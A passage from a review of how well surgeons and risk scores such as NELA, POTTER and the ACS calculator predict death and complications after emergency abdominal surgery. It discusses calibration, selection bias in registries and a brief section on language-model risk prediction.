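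For all five outcomes, POTTER's figures alone ranked patients better than the surgeons did when they combined those figures with their own judgment. This is some of the most direct evidence that overriding a score makes predictions worse. However, the surgeons had only written facts and never saw the patients. They could weigh those facts differently from POTTER, but they couldn't notice anything at the bedside, which is the best reason to override a score.

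### How much judgment adds

Another way to test surgeons' judgment is to add it to a score and see whether the predictions improve. Yang and colleagues found five studies that did this, not counting the SNAP-2 study behind the SORT formula. On average, the combined model's c-statistic was 0.07 higher than that of judgment alone and 0.04 higher than that of the score alone.

The average gain of 0.04 is probably too high. One of the five studies is the American one, *Quantifying the Prognostic Value of Preoperative Surgeon Intuition* (Marwaha, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2023), in which adding intuition to the clinical data left the c-statistic for complications unchanged at 0.83. Intuition alone reached 0.70. Yang and colleagues used the study's separate results for senior surgeons and trainees, which were 0.86 and 0.87 for the combined model. Using the overall result instead lowers the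 average gain over the score to about 0.03. The largest gain of the five, 0.06, comes from a study of 25 patients rated by one surgeon, and excluding that study as well lowers the average to 0.02.

The study by Marwaha and colleagues, however, put surgeons' intuition at a disadvantage. Just before each operation, they sent the surgeon a text message asking whether the patient's risk was below average, average or above average. With only three possible answers, many patients got the same rating and could not be ranked against each other. The clinical model could learn from 9,182 patients, but only 216 had a surgeon's rating. The combined model also used only some of the clinical facts. It still reached 0.83, possibly because the surgeons' answers made up for the facts it left out.

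Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The role of surgeon's intuition for acute type A aortic dissection*, found that adding surgeons' judgment to a risk score slightly improved predictions of death in an emergency. An aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. When it affects the part nearest the heart, about half of patients die within two days without surgery. Before operating, surgeons in Guangdong, China, rated 161 such patients from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to die, and 16 of them died. The c-statistic was 0.710 for the ratings, 0.740 for GERAADA, a score built from a German registry of the condition, and 0.761 for the two together.

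The surgeons could tell the sicker patients from the others. Of the 87 patients they rated below 7, three died, compared with 13 of the 74 they rated 7 or higher. But a rating that high was supposed to mean death was "very likely", and 61 of those 74 patients survived. The ratings are useful for ranking patients by risk, but they would have badly misled a family who took them literally.

Yang and colleagues count this study among five in which a score had a statistically significant advantage over surgeons. That looks like a mistake, because the plausible ranges for the two c-statistics overlap almost completely. Wu and colleagues did find a statistically significant improvement when they added the surgeons' ratings to the score. But that result is based on 16 deaths, and they tested the combined model on the same patients they had used to build it. The surgeons also knew the standard scores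 well, so their ratings may not have been independent of those scores.

### Whether surgeons predict emergencies less well

A few results suggest that surgeons predict less accurately before emergency operations, when they have often just met the patient and have less information and less time to think. Marwaha and colleagues found that surgeons were worse at ranking patients by their risk of complications before urgent operations (c-statistic 0.65) than before planned ones (0.71).

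Yang and colleagues also cite a German study of 1,077 patients by Markus and colleagues (2005). Surgeons predicted 29% too many events in planned surgery and 21% too few in emergencies. They were closer than POSSUM for planned operations but further off for emergencies. The review's text calls these events deaths, but its tables list the study under complications, as do Dilaver and colleagues, so the figures almost certainly refer to complications. The surgeons made their estimates after operating, so they expected too few complications in emergencies even though they had already seen how much pus or dead bowel there was.

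Surgeons may underestimate risk in emergencies more because the patients are sicker than because the operations are urgent. *How Accurate is Cardiac Surgeons' Prediction of Operative Mortality Rate?* (Oo and Chan, 2023) reviewed four studies with 6,795 heart surgery patients. Compared with the scores, surgeons tended to overestimate low and moderate risks and underestimate high ones. Hobson and colleagues likewise suspected that clinicians underestimated deaths among emergency patients whose true risk was above 90%. If surgeons avoid extreme figures, their estimates will be too low more often in emergencies because more of the patients are close to death.

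But the pattern isn't consistent. The Pittsburgh surgeons slightly overestimated deaths in a very sick group, and the surgeons who assessed written cases overestimated them by a lot. The bypass surgeons studied by Cornwell and colleagues overestimated the risk in both planned and urgent operations, though by less in the urgent ones. A hospital therefore can't correct its surgeons' emergency estimates by a standard amount without first checking whether they are too high or too low.

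### Experience and feedback

Senior surgeons ranked patients by risk more accurately than trainees in three of the four studies that reported c-statistics for both. In the amputation study, the c-statistics for death within 30 days were 0.79 for senior surgeons and 0.70 for trainees. Senior surgeons had an even larger lead in predicting who would need another operation, perhaps because surgical experience teaches more about reoperation than about death. The two groups were almost level for death within a year, at 0.73 and 0.72. In the study by Marwaha and colleagues, senior surgeons had a c-statistic of 0.72 for complications, while trainees, at 0.56, did little better than chance.

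In a New Zealand study by Woodfield and colleagues (2017), less experienced surgeons predicted complications better. The c-statistic was 0.85 for the most junior surgeons, 0.82 for senior trainees and 0.76 for fully qualified surgeons. However, 24 people made 92% of the predictions, so a few unusually good juniors could have produced this result.

Huckaby and colleagues also compared the estimates of surgeons with at least five years in practice with those of less experienced surgeons. They found no clear difference in how high the estimates were, but this comparison did not measure accuracy.

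Feedback may improve surgeons' predictions more than experience does. Woodfield and colleagues told surgeons how their earlier predictions had turned out, then asked them to predict complications in new patients. The c-statistic of the surgeons' predictions rose from 0.78 to 0.90. According to Dilaver and colleagues, the patients had also changed, since 24.1% had complications before the feedback and 15.8% afterwards. But POSSUM's c-statistic for the same patients rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so having patients whose complications were easier to predict probably explains about a quarter of the surgeons' improvement. Other changes between the two periods could explain some of the rest.

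If the result holds up elsewhere, it weakens one argument for keeping to the score, which is that surgeons seldom get quick, clear feedback on their forecasts. Hospitals could partly fix this by keeping better records. Yang and colleagues suggest routinely collecting surgeons' predictions, as an American programme for veterans' heart surgery has done. But the New Zealand result is about ranking patients by their risk of complications, and a department with eight cases of dead bowel a year would still have few deaths from that condition to learn from.

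### Language models as a third forecaster

Surgeons may note findings that a score has no field for, such as tenderness that the scan doesn't explain, and a language model can use those notes to predict risk. *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Alba and colleagues (2025) that tried this with the notes of 84,875 surgical patients. The study used models trained on medical text, which were far smaller than today's leading models. For six outcomes, including death within 30 days, their c-statistics ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, about as good as the ACS calculator's, though they identified a somewhat smaller share of the patients who went on to have complications. Such models partly use surgeons' judgment, because the notes include surgeons' impressions.

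Direct comparisons between surgeons and prediction tools are still rare. *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (2026) compares a language-model-based predictor for lung cancer surgery with surgeons who had 2 to 33 years of experience. The surgeons received only clinical data from before the operation and said whether each patient was likely to have complications. Like surgeons judging written cases, they could not examine the patients. They wrongly expected complications in about 20% of the patients who had none.

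In *Evaluation of the reliability of large language models for ASA-PS classification*, Iwabu, Juri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 to assign ASA class in 32 heart and blood vessel surgery cases. The models, both since replaced by newer ones, matched the consensus of five specialists in 59% to 75% of cases, compared with 42% for trainee doctors. This shows that they can grade patients much as specialists do, but not that they can predict who will die. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* tests predictions of real outcomes after emergency surgery for aortic dissection, but it compares GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 with conventional machine learning, not with surgeons. No study seems to have compared a current language model with surgeons estimating the risk for their own emergency patients.

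### When the surgeon and the score disagree

Average accuracy doesn't show whether surgeons are right to override a score, because surgeons and the score roughly agree on most patients. Surgeons can also be right about one kind of override and wrong about another, which an average hides. In the following invented example, a surgeon and a score each estimate the risk of death for 1,000 patients.

| | Patients | Score | Surgeon | Deaths |
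|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 800 | 5% | 5% | 40 (5%) |
| Surgeon puts the risk higher | 100 | 10% | 30% | 30 (30%) |
| Surgeon puts the risk lower | 100 | 30% | 10% | 30 (30%) |

The surgeon and the score have the same c-statistic (0.72), Brier score (0.084) and observed-to-expected ratio (1.25), but the surgeon is exactly right whenever they raise the risk and badly wrong whenever they lower it. The hospital should therefore take this surgeon's worries seriously and be very wary of their reassurance. Because the overall figures are identical, it could learn this only by looking separately at the 200 patients on whom the surgeon and the score disagree.

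Two studies of heart surgery found many patients for whom the surgeon's estimate and the calculated risk differed widely. Bakaeen and colleagues (2010), in *Aortic valve replacement*, compared surgeons' estimates with a risk model's for 317 patients at an American veterans' hospital. The c-statistics were nearly identical, at 0.73 and 0.75, but in 122 patients (38%) one estimate was at least twice the other. Cornwell and colleagues found gaps that large in 113 of their 181 bypass patients (62%).

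For 60 of the 113 bypass patients, surgeons had considered something the model left out, most often a possible need for an additional procedure, poor mobility or liver disease. In the valve study, they had done so for only 40 of the 122 patients. For the other 82, the surgeons and the model seem to have weighed much the same facts differently, and Grove and Meehl would expect the surgeons to do worse in those cases.

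Neither study's abstract reports whether surgeons or scores were right about the patients on whom their estimates differed most. The bypass study offers a clue, because surgeons had called all its patients high-risk. The surgeons' estimates implied about 22 deaths and the model's about 14, but 11 patients died within 30 days or before leaving hospital. Surgeons in the PARTNER trials similarly overestimated the risk of high-risk patients. But these totals don't distinguish patients with a specific hidden danger, which surgeons may judge well, from patients who just seemed frail or unwell.

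Comparing surgeons' estimates with a model's patient by patient can mislead if one set is too high or too low overall. *Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery* compares three surgeons with a model for predicting complications, using net reclassification, which measures how often one forecast moves patients' risk in the right direction compared with another. Among patients who had complications, the surgeons scored very badly, between −44% and −98%. This seems to be mainly because the model overestimated complications overall and the surgeons underestimated them, so the surgeons gave lower figures to almost everyone. They ranked patients by risk about as well as the model did. A fair test of overrides would first correct each set of estimates for its overall error.

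It would also have to specify who enters the data, because the score can depend on that. In *Discordant American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification between anesthesiologists and surgeons*, the two specialties gave the same ASA class to 67% of 46,284 patients. When they differed, the surgeon chose the healthier class 79% of the time. A surgeon who enters a lower ASA class into the ACS calculator and then raises the calculated risk may partly be offsetting the effect of that entry.

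The study must also be large enough. Suppose that surgeons and a score disagree strongly about 38% of emergency patients, as in the valve study, and that for those patients the score predicts an average risk of death of 5% and the surgeons predict 10%. A study of 150 patients would include 57 of them. The score would predict about three deaths and the surgeons about six, which is too small a difference to show who was more accurate. With 1,300 patients, the predictions would be about 25 and 49 deaths, and the results would usually show which was closer. Separating the overrides by direction and by reason would take several times as many patients. The surgeons would also have to record their estimates and reasons before operating, so that the outcome couldn't influence them.

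No such study seems to exist for emergency surgery. Wong and colleagues may already have the data for part of one, since SNAP-2 recorded both a SORT risk and a clinical estimate for thousands of patients. They could count deaths among the patients for whom the two disagreed, separately for planned and emergency operations.

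## How accurate the scores are in emergency patients

Hyder and colleagues (2016) found that the NSQIP registry's predictions of death were better for emergencies than for planned operations by the two most common measures. Many doctors assume that risk scores are less accurate in emergencies. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as an open question how accurate scores built mostly on planned surgery are in emergency patients.

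The researchers chose digestive and blood vessel operations that surgeons perform both as emergencies and as planned procedures. They matched emergency and planned patients who had the same procedure code in the same year, which gave a sample of 37,154.

| | Emergency | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic for death | 0.927 | 0.887 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Brier score in samples where 6.5% died | 0.058 | 0.057 |
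| Brier score in samples where 1.7% died | 0.034 | 0.016 |

The registry's models predicted about 27% more deaths than occurred in planned surgery, but 3% too few in emergencies. The published margin of error for the emergency ratio of actual to predicted deaths, 1.028 to 1.033, is implausibly narrow for a sample of this size. Even a realistic margin would not come near 0.79, the ratio for planned surgery.

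The study found that the registry's predictions underestimated emergency deaths by only 3%, and were clearly worse for emergencies on just one measure, the Brier score in samples with few deaths. Later researchers have sometimes reported the opposite. Kokkinakis, Kritsotakis and Paterakis (2023), in *Prospective multicenter external validation of postoperative mortality prediction tools*, cite the study as evidence that the predictions are worse in emergencies and underestimate deaths there.

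### Why emergencies are easier to rank but harder to call

Most people who have part of the bowel removed in a planned operation were well enough to wait for it. Those who have it removed in an emergency range from stable patients to patients in septic shock. This wider range of illness raises the c-statistic even if the score is no better, as an invented example shows.

| | Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths |
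|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, fitter | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Planned, less fit | 500 | 3% | 15 |
| Emergency, stable | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| Emergency, ill | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Emergency, in shock | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The predicted risk is exactly right for all five groups, but the c-statistic is 0.63 for the planned patients and 0.83 for the emergencies. This is because the emergency patients differ much more in risk.

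A score can rank patients well and still leave a lot of doubt about each one. A prediction that every planned patient would survive would be right for 98% of them. Among the 100 emergency patients in shock, the score predicts who will live no better than a coin toss. The expected Brier score is 0.020 for the planned patients and 0.064 for the emergencies. Surgeons who call emergencies unpredictable are right in this sense, but their own forecasts are just as uncertain unless they know something that further separates those 100 patients by risk.

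Because Brier scores depend on the death rate, Hyder and colleagues compared emergency and planned samples in which the same share of patients died. When 6.5% died, the two samples had almost the same score. When 1.7% died, the emergency predictions scored 0.034, which is worse than the 0.017 they would have scored by giving every patient a 1.7% risk. In 1,000 such patients, the squared errors add up to 34, and the 17 patients who died can account for at most 17 of that. At least half of the error therefore came from survivors, so the models must have given many survivors a substantial risk of death.

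This could mean that the models overestimate risk in milder emergencies, or it could result from how the researchers selected the samples. If the models do overestimate risk, a surgeon may be right to consider the figure too high for an emergency patient who is fairly well. The ACS calculator's adjustment setting couldn't correct this, because it only raises risks.

### The ACS calculator in emergency abdominal surgery

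Long and colleagues tested the ACS calculator on 227 emergency general surgery patients at each of its three adjustment settings. The average predicted risk of death was 5.7% with no adjustment (about 13 deaths), 8.5% at setting 2 (19 deaths) and 14.8% at setting 3 (34 deaths). About 18 patients (7.9%) died. The difference between 18 deaths and either 13 or 19 could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish which of the first two settings is more accurate, but the predictions at setting 3 were clearly too high. The study also can't show whether surgeons would have raised the risk for the right patients.

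Kokkinakis and colleagues came closer to testing that. They followed 631 patients who had emergency laparotomies at ten hospitals in Greece and one in Cyprus between January 2020 and May 2021. Before each operation, the surgeon put the risk of death in one of four bands. The researchers then raised the calculator's setting whenever its figure was lower than the surgeon's band. The calculator's average predicted risk of death was 12.2% before this adjustment and 18.1% after it, and 16.3% of the patients died.

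The adjusted risks were well calibrated, unlike the unadjusted ones, but the adjustment didn't reduce the overall error. Kokkinakis and colleagues measured this with a scaled Brier score, which gives the share of error that a forecast removes compared with predicting the average death rate for everyone. The unadjusted calculator removed 22.4% and the adjusted one 20.6%, a difference well within chance. The calculator's large fixed steps may have moved the average predicted risk closer to the actual death rate while overshooting for many individual patients.

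The unadjusted calculator predicted too few deaths in this study, but that doesn't prove its formula is wrong. The same patients might have died less often in American hospitals, and the study ran through the first waves of COVID-19. An observed-to-expected ratio can't distinguish between an inaccurate score and worse care.

Scotton, La Greca and colleagues (2023), in *Can the American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Accurately Predict*, applied the calculator to 2,749 emergency operations at six Italian hospitals. It predicted 133 deaths, and 131 patients died. The c-statistic was 0.932, but about 60% of the operations were for appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder. Few patients die from these conditions, so the sickest patients were easy to pick out. The calculator did less well in the more complex operations.

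The calculator predicted individual patients' risks less well than it predicted the total. Its Brier score for death was 0.041. Giving every patient the actual death rate of 4.8% would have scored about 0.045, so the calculator removed only about a tenth of the error. Scotton and colleagues count any score below 0.25 as informative, but 0.25 is the score for giving everyone a 50% risk.

The scores predicted complications much less accurately than deaths. The table shows observed-to-expected ratios from the Italian study and from Ergin and colleagues' Istanbul study of emergency bowel cancer surgery.

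| Outcome within 30 days | Italy | Istanbul |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.0 | 1.03 |
| Cardiac complication | 2.9 | 3.62 |
| Pneumonia | 1.9 | 3.48 |
| Infection of the surgical site | 2.6 | 3.15 |
| Sepsis | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| Leak where the surgeon joined the bowel | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| Kidney failure | 3.2 | 1.29 |
| Blood clot in a vein or lung | 0.6 | 0.91 |

Differing definitions may explain part of the Istanbul results, but they are a weaker explanation for the Italian ones, because the researchers there took care to follow the registry's definitions. *Predicting Postoperative Complications for Acute Care Surgery Patients* (2017), an American study, covers 95 patients who had emergency laparotomies. The calculator was accurate for death, pneumonia, cardiac complications and kidney failure, but it underestimated wound infections (9.3% predicted, 20% actual) and serious complications (26% predicted,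 39% actual).

The low forecasts for pneumonia and heart trouble may therefore have more to do with the hospitals, or how they record complications, than with emergencies. Wound infection is different, because Long and colleagues also found a poor match for it. One likely reason is that the calculator has no field for how dirty the wound is. In Istanbul, 49% of the operations involved a contaminated or infected wound, and the calculator ranked patients by their risk of wound infection little better than chance (c-statistic 0.544).

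According to Kokkinakis and colleagues, a 2021 meta-analysis of the calculator in emergency abdominal surgery found only retrospective studies, most of them too small to give a firm answer.

### Scores built only on emergencies

The NELA score is based only on emergency laparotomies. Eugene, Oliver and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Development and internal validation of a novel risk adjustment model*, using the records of 38,830 patients who had the operation between December 2013 and November 2015. Of these patients, 4,458 (11.5%) died within 30 days. The researchers took possible risk factors from older scores, national guidelines and clinical experts, then fitted a logistic regression.

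Some measurements don't have a straight-line relationship with risk, so the team transformed them. For example, very low and very high blood sodium can both be bad signs, and a single weight per unit of sodium would make one of them look safe. The finished score had a c-statistic of 0.863, or 0.861 after correcting for the fact that it was tested on the same patients used to build it.

This score needed facts that surgeons learn only by operating. In *Development and validation of a prognostic model for death*, Eugene, Kuryba and colleagues (2023) presented a shorter score with 13 inputs that are available before surgery. These include age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood results, urgency, ASA class, the reason for surgery, and whether the surgeon expects to find cancer or contamination.

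The team built the shorter score on 40,816 patients from December 2016 to November 2018 and tested it on 11,187 from the following year. The c-statistic was 0.86, and the predicted risks differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The score worked about equally well whatever the reason for surgery, including a failing blood supply to the bowel, for which the 2013 ACS model had underestimated deaths. The score took effect on 1 April 2023, according to NELA's *Audit Info Documents*.

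Researchers in Copenhagen have since tested it on 679 patients, of whom 13.3% died. *External Validation of the NELA Prognostic Model in Emergency Abdominal Surgery* (2025) reports a c-statistic of 0.87, and the longer version did about as well. The average gap between predicted and observed risk grew to 4.2 percentage points, although chance widens that gap in small samples.

Soliman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of HAS model in predicting mortality after emergency laparotomy*, compared the shorter NELA score with HAS (the model based on blood results, ASA class and muscle) in 117 British patients. The c-statistics were 0.80 for NELA and 0.90 for HAS, a difference that could be due to chance. For HAS, 0.90 is more believable than the 0.96 and 0.97 in studies by its makers.

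POTTER has been tested on more patients outside the data used to build it than any other emergency score, although those patients came from the same registry. In *Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk*, El Hechi, Maurer and colleagues (2021) applied it to all 59,955 patients who had emergency general surgery in NSQIP in 2017. The c-statistic for death was 0.93 for all patients and 0.86 for those who had a laparotomy, a drop one would expect in a group where nearly everyone is ill. For complications overall, it fell from 0.83 to 0.77. The team, which included POTTER's makers, measured only how well the score ranked patients.

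Panossian and colleagues (2025) prospectively tested POTTER in laparotomy patients at two hospitals. Bedrikovetski, Murshed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for predicting 30-day mortality after emergency laparotomy*, give its c-statistic in that study as 0.90. The American College of Surgeons says the study confirmed that POTTER is accurate and easy to use.

POTTER's percentages did badly in Greece. Kokkinakis and colleagues could calculate it for only 486 of their 631 patients, largely because two hospitals didn't routinely measure albumin before surgery. It predicted an average risk of 8.9%, and about 15% of those patients died. (The paper gives that death rate to the patients without a POTTER score, but only the reverse adds up to the study's 103 deaths.)

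### Comparing the scores with one another

*Emergency laparotomy preoperative risk assessment tool performance* (Hewitt, Milton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 82 studies of 17 tools. P-POSSUM appeared in 42 of them, the NELA score in 12 and the ACS calculator in 5. Half the studies had fewer than about 200 patients, and the period over which deaths were counted ranged from 28 days to four years, so the reviewers couldn't pool the results. They concluded that the tools generally predicted deaths accurately and that none had proved better than the rest. But the reviewers compared only total deaths with total predictions, which can hide predictions that were too high for some patients and too low for others.

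Two British studies each compared risk scores on a single group of patients. Hassan, AbdelSaid and colleagues (2026), in *30-Day mortality risk predictors for emergency laparotomy*, studied 227 patients in Kent who had surgery in 2018–19. Irem, Wang Yean Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Laparotomy Outcomes*, studied 138 patients at two London hospitals in 2023–24. The expected deaths in the table are calculated from each paper's average predictions.

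| | C-statistic, Kent | Expected deaths, Kent (15 died) | C-statistic, London | Expected deaths, London (16 died) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELA score, before surgery | 0.869 | 25 | 0.863 | 13 |
| ACS calculator | 0.877 | 14 | 0.826 | 12 |
| P-POSSUM | 0.828 | 31 | – | – |
| SORT | 0.822 | 18 | – | – |

Hassan and colleagues call the NELA score the best of the four and write that it had the highest c-statistic, but in their results the ACS calculator's was slightly higher. With only 15 deaths, that difference is not meaningful. Their better argument is that the NELA score gave a risk of 10% or more to 11 of the 15 patients who died, while the ACS calculator did so for only 8. But the NELA score also gave a risk of 10% or more to 39 survivors, against 24 for the ACS calculator. Its risk estimates were higher in general, so a hospital using the ACS calculator could identify more of the patients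 who die by choosing a lower cut-off.

Irem and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the scores, and with 16 deaths they could have detected only a very large one.

In *Predictive Performance of NELA Versus P-POSSUM Mortality Scores*, a study from Manchester, Barghash, Iskandar and colleagues (2022) mistakenly report that 3.25 times as many patients died as the NELA score predicted. They divided the death rate of 10.4% by the median prediction of 3.2%, when they should have used the average prediction. The average must have been considerably higher, because the median was 17.2% among the patients who died and some predictions reached 84.9%. Their c-statistics are more reliable, at 0.791 for the NELA score and 0.784 for P-POSSUM.

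The Greek study had 103 deaths, more than the Manchester study or either of the two British comparisons of 2026. The NELA score ranked patients best in the Greek study, with a c-statistic of 0.85. The ACS calculator had the lowest overall error and varied least between hospitals. P-POSSUM had a c-statistic of 0.79, but its predicted risks were so far off that it removed only 1.5% of the error. Kokkinakis and colleagues note that earlier comparisons in other countries mostly favoured the NELA score, though none of those had more than 60 deaths.

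Models built only for emergency surgery have so far predicted outcomes slightly better than general ones, or no better. In these comparisons, a calculator built on all kinds of surgery performed about as well as two scores built only on emergencies. There is still good reason to expect a gain from separate models. Scotton and colleagues cite evidence that risk factors and types of operation affect complications differently in emergency and planned surgery, and that surgeons should therefore have a separate model for each.

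More flexible models haven't clearly improved accuracy either. Bedrikovetski and colleagues trained four neural networks on Australian laparotomy records and tested them on 1,674 operations. The NELA score had a c-statistic of 0.836, a plain logistic regression 0.824 and the best network 0.817. The networks were small and didn't include vital signs, so this was a modest test. Still, the result fits the view that scores are limited more by missing information about emergency patients than by their formulas.

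### When the death rate falls

A score that was accurate when new will predict too many deaths if care improves. NELA's *Patient Information* gives a 30-day death rate of 11.8% in the audit's first year. NELA reports that the rate was down to 8.1% by the tenth year (April 2023 to April 2024).

Suppose a score was exactly right in the first year and the patients were equally ill in the tenth. It would have predicted about 2,780 deaths among the tenth year's 23,560 patients, but about 1,910 died, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.69. Statisticians would correct the score by multiplying each patient's predicted odds of death by about 0.66, which would lower a 10% risk to 6.8% and a 5% risk to 3.4%. Until they did, every patient with a predicted risk between 5% and about 7.4% would be classed as high-risk even though their true risk was under 5%.

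The real drift is probably smaller, because some of the fall may come from operating on less ill patients, which the score would already have taken into account.

When NELA updated its score in October 2020, it kept the same inputs and recalculated their weights using data from the audit's fourth to sixth years. It warned that it didn't know whether other apps had adopted the new weights, so a surgeon and an anaesthetist using different apps could get different NELA scores for the same patient. The shorter score may also have outdated weights. Its makers built it on patients of whom 10% died, but it came into use at the start of a year in which 8.1% died. If NELA kept the original weights, the score may have overestimated risk from the start.

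P-POSSUM is the extreme case, since its weights come from patients who had surgery between 1993 and 1995. It overestimated deaths even in the Greek study, where the death rate was so high that the other three scores underestimated it.

Using a score in another country can have a similar effect. Among the Australian patients, the actual odds of death were only a little over half what the NELA score predicted, so a predicted 10% meant a real risk of between 5% and 6%. The error was about the same at every level of risk, which makes it easy to correct. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers assumed that everyone who left hospital alive within 30 days survived to day 30. That part is probably small, since only one of the 16 deaths in the London study happened after the patient had gone home.

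### Transfers, missing results and the highest risks

Studies in several countries have shown that scores can give inaccurate risk percentages when used in later years or in hospitals other than those where they were developed, and that the ACS calculator underestimates the risk of wound infection after emergency surgery. Other suspected weaknesses have been tested much less, and some of the evidence contradicts them.

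Scores might miss the extra danger to patients transferred from another hospital, who often arrive after a delay. In the Australian data, 7.5% of transferred patients died, compared with 6.2% of the others. Transfer no longer predicted death independently once Bedrikovetski and colleagues adjusted for age, lactate, sepsis, ASA class and similar factors. Most of the extra risk seems to be reflected in how ill the patients are when they reach the surgeon.

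Missing test results might also hide the sickest patients. Only 2,944 of the 8,293 Australian records were complete, but 7.6% of the patients with complete records died, compared with 5.9% of those with gaps, perhaps because doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well. In Greece, patients who lacked a POTTER score died more often than those who had one, though the difference could have been due to chance. The NELA score's c-statistic in Australia was almost the same in the complete records (0.828) as in all of them (0.836).

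Adding what surgeons find when they open the abdomen did not significantly change how well the NELA score ranked patients by risk. When Irem and colleagues recalculated the score after surgery, its c-statistic rose from 0.863 to 0.878. In Manchester it fell from 0.791 to 0.761. A finding such as a long stretch of dead bowel can greatly change one patient's outlook, but such findings may be too rare, or too closely related to information already in the score, to change the ranking of a whole group.

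The evidence on the highest-risk patients is contradictory. *Beyond high-risk* covers 161,337 NELA patients, including 5,193 with a predicted risk of death of 50% or more.

| Predicted risk of death within 30 days | Patients | Died within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 2,437 | 57% |
| 60–69% | 1,484 | 66% |
| 70–79% | 840 | 73% |
| 80% or more | 423 | 83% |

The deaths match the predictions closely, but they include patients who died in the second and third months. The death rate within 30 days must have been lower, so the NELA score was probably somewhat too high for these patients. But Kokkinakis and colleagues found that the score underestimated the risk for the patients in most danger, even after they had recalibrated it for Greek hospitals. A surgeon who doubts a predicted risk of 70% therefore has no general reason to raise it rather than lower it.

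Both studies also include only patients who had surgery. The Royal College of Anaesthetists reports that most patients who need an emergency laparotomy but don't have one have a predicted risk above 50%. If surgeons tend to operate on the more robust patients in this range, the score could be too high for the patients who had surgery but about right, or even too low, for those the surgeons turned down.

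## The patients missing from the registries

Most surgical registries record only patients who had an operation. A score built from such a registry estimates the risk of death among patients whom surgeons chose to operate on, yet surgeons often consult it while deciding whether to operate. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025), van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues warn that such a score may not hold for the wider group of patients whose treatment is undecided. For example, the makers of EuroSCORE, the heart surgery score, used only patients who had had heart surgery, but others suggested using it to help decide whether to operate. Van Geloven and colleagues also cite a review of 58 studies predicting death in patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies included only patients who were already on the machine, although the stated main aim of 11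 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

### How surgeons' choices get into the score

Suppose 100 emergency patients have the same recorded data. At the bedside, 60 look robust and 40 look frail, but the registry has no field for the difference. Surgery would carry a 30% risk of death for the robust patients and an 80% risk for the frail ones. Surgeons operate on all 60 robust patients and 10 of the frail ones.

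| | Patients | Risk of death with surgery | Patients who have surgery | Deaths after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 60 | 30% | 60 | 18 |
| Frail | 40 | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 50% | 70 | 26 (37%) |

The registry shows 26 deaths after 70 operations, so the score gives every patient with the same recorded data a 37% risk. If surgeons had operated on all 100 patients, half would have died. A surgeon who looks at a frail patient and puts the risk at 80% is right to override the score. A less experienced surgeon who trusts the score and operates on the 30 frail patients whom others turned down would expect 11 of them to die, but 24 would.

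Testing the score at another hospital wouldn't reveal the problem if the surgeons there choose patients in the same way, because 37% of the patients they operate on would die too. The error arises because surgeons select patients using information that the registry doesn't record. If they had picked 70 of the 100 at random, the registry would have shown a death rate of about 50%. The score therefore reflects past surgeons' judgment, even though it looks like an independent check on that judgment.

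Adding a field for frailty would help, but the risk estimate for frail patients would be based on only 10 operations. If surgeons had picked the strongest 10 of the 40 frail patients, the estimate would also be too low for the other 30.

Selection can also make surgeons look worse at predicting than they are. In this example, the score doesn't distinguish between the 100 patients at all, while the surgeon can tell the robust from the frail. If everyone had surgery, the surgeon's c-statistic would be 0.74. Among the 70 who have surgery, it is only 0.63, because the surgeon has already turned away most of the patients who looked most likely to die. Studies of deaths after surgery leave out the patients who were turned away, so they can't show whether those decisions were right.

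The missing patients also distort comparisons between hospitals. A hospital that operated on all 100 patients would have an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.35, while one that operated only on the 60 robust patients would have a ratio of 0.81, even if their surgeons were equally skilled. Real hospitals do differ in how readily they operate. Castillo-Angeles, Salim and Havens (2026), in *Non-Operative Management in Emergency General Surgery*, compared American hospitals by the ratio of older emergency patients who had surgery to those who didn't. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found this ratio was about twice as high at hospitals near the top of the range as at those near the bottom.

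For some conditions, the patients who have surgery are the sicker ones. With a blocked small bowel, for example, surgeons may wait and operate only on patients who don't improve. These patients are then overrepresented in the registry, and its death rate may be too high for a patient who has surgery early. The 4% risk for the woman with the blocked bowel is based on patients whose surgeons decided to operate. It could be too low for her if surgeons tend to turn down patients who have lost as much weight as she has, or too high if most patients in the registry waited longer for surgery.

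### The first national figures on patients who had no operation

In May 2026, NELA published its first national audit of NoLap patients, who don't have an emergency laparotomy even though their condition would normally call for one. It covers 943 patients at 91 hospitals in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between April 2024 and March 2025, all with a suspected perforation or a failing blood supply to the bowel. Their median predicted risk of death with surgery was 41.0%. Of the 919 patients with a recorded date for the decision not to operate, 80.2% died within 30 days of that decision. The death rate was 77.2% for patients with a perforation and 86.9% for those with a failing blood supply.

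The middle half of the predicted risks ran from 24.4% to 58.8%, spread fairly evenly around the median, so the average was probably close to the median, at about 41%. If the 919 patients had had surgery and the score was accurate for them, about 380 would have died. About 740 did die, but the difference of some 360 deaths doesn't show that surgery would have saved that many people.

But the 41% comes from patients whom surgeons had accepted for surgery. The teams had reasons for turning the others down, and in most cases more than one.

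| Recorded reason for not operating | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Several long-term illnesses | 67.1% |
| Frailty | 57.3% |
| High NELA score | 52.0% |
| Unsuitable for high-dependency or intensive care | 35.3% |
| Too unwell for surgery | 31.4% |
| Advanced cancer | 19.0% |
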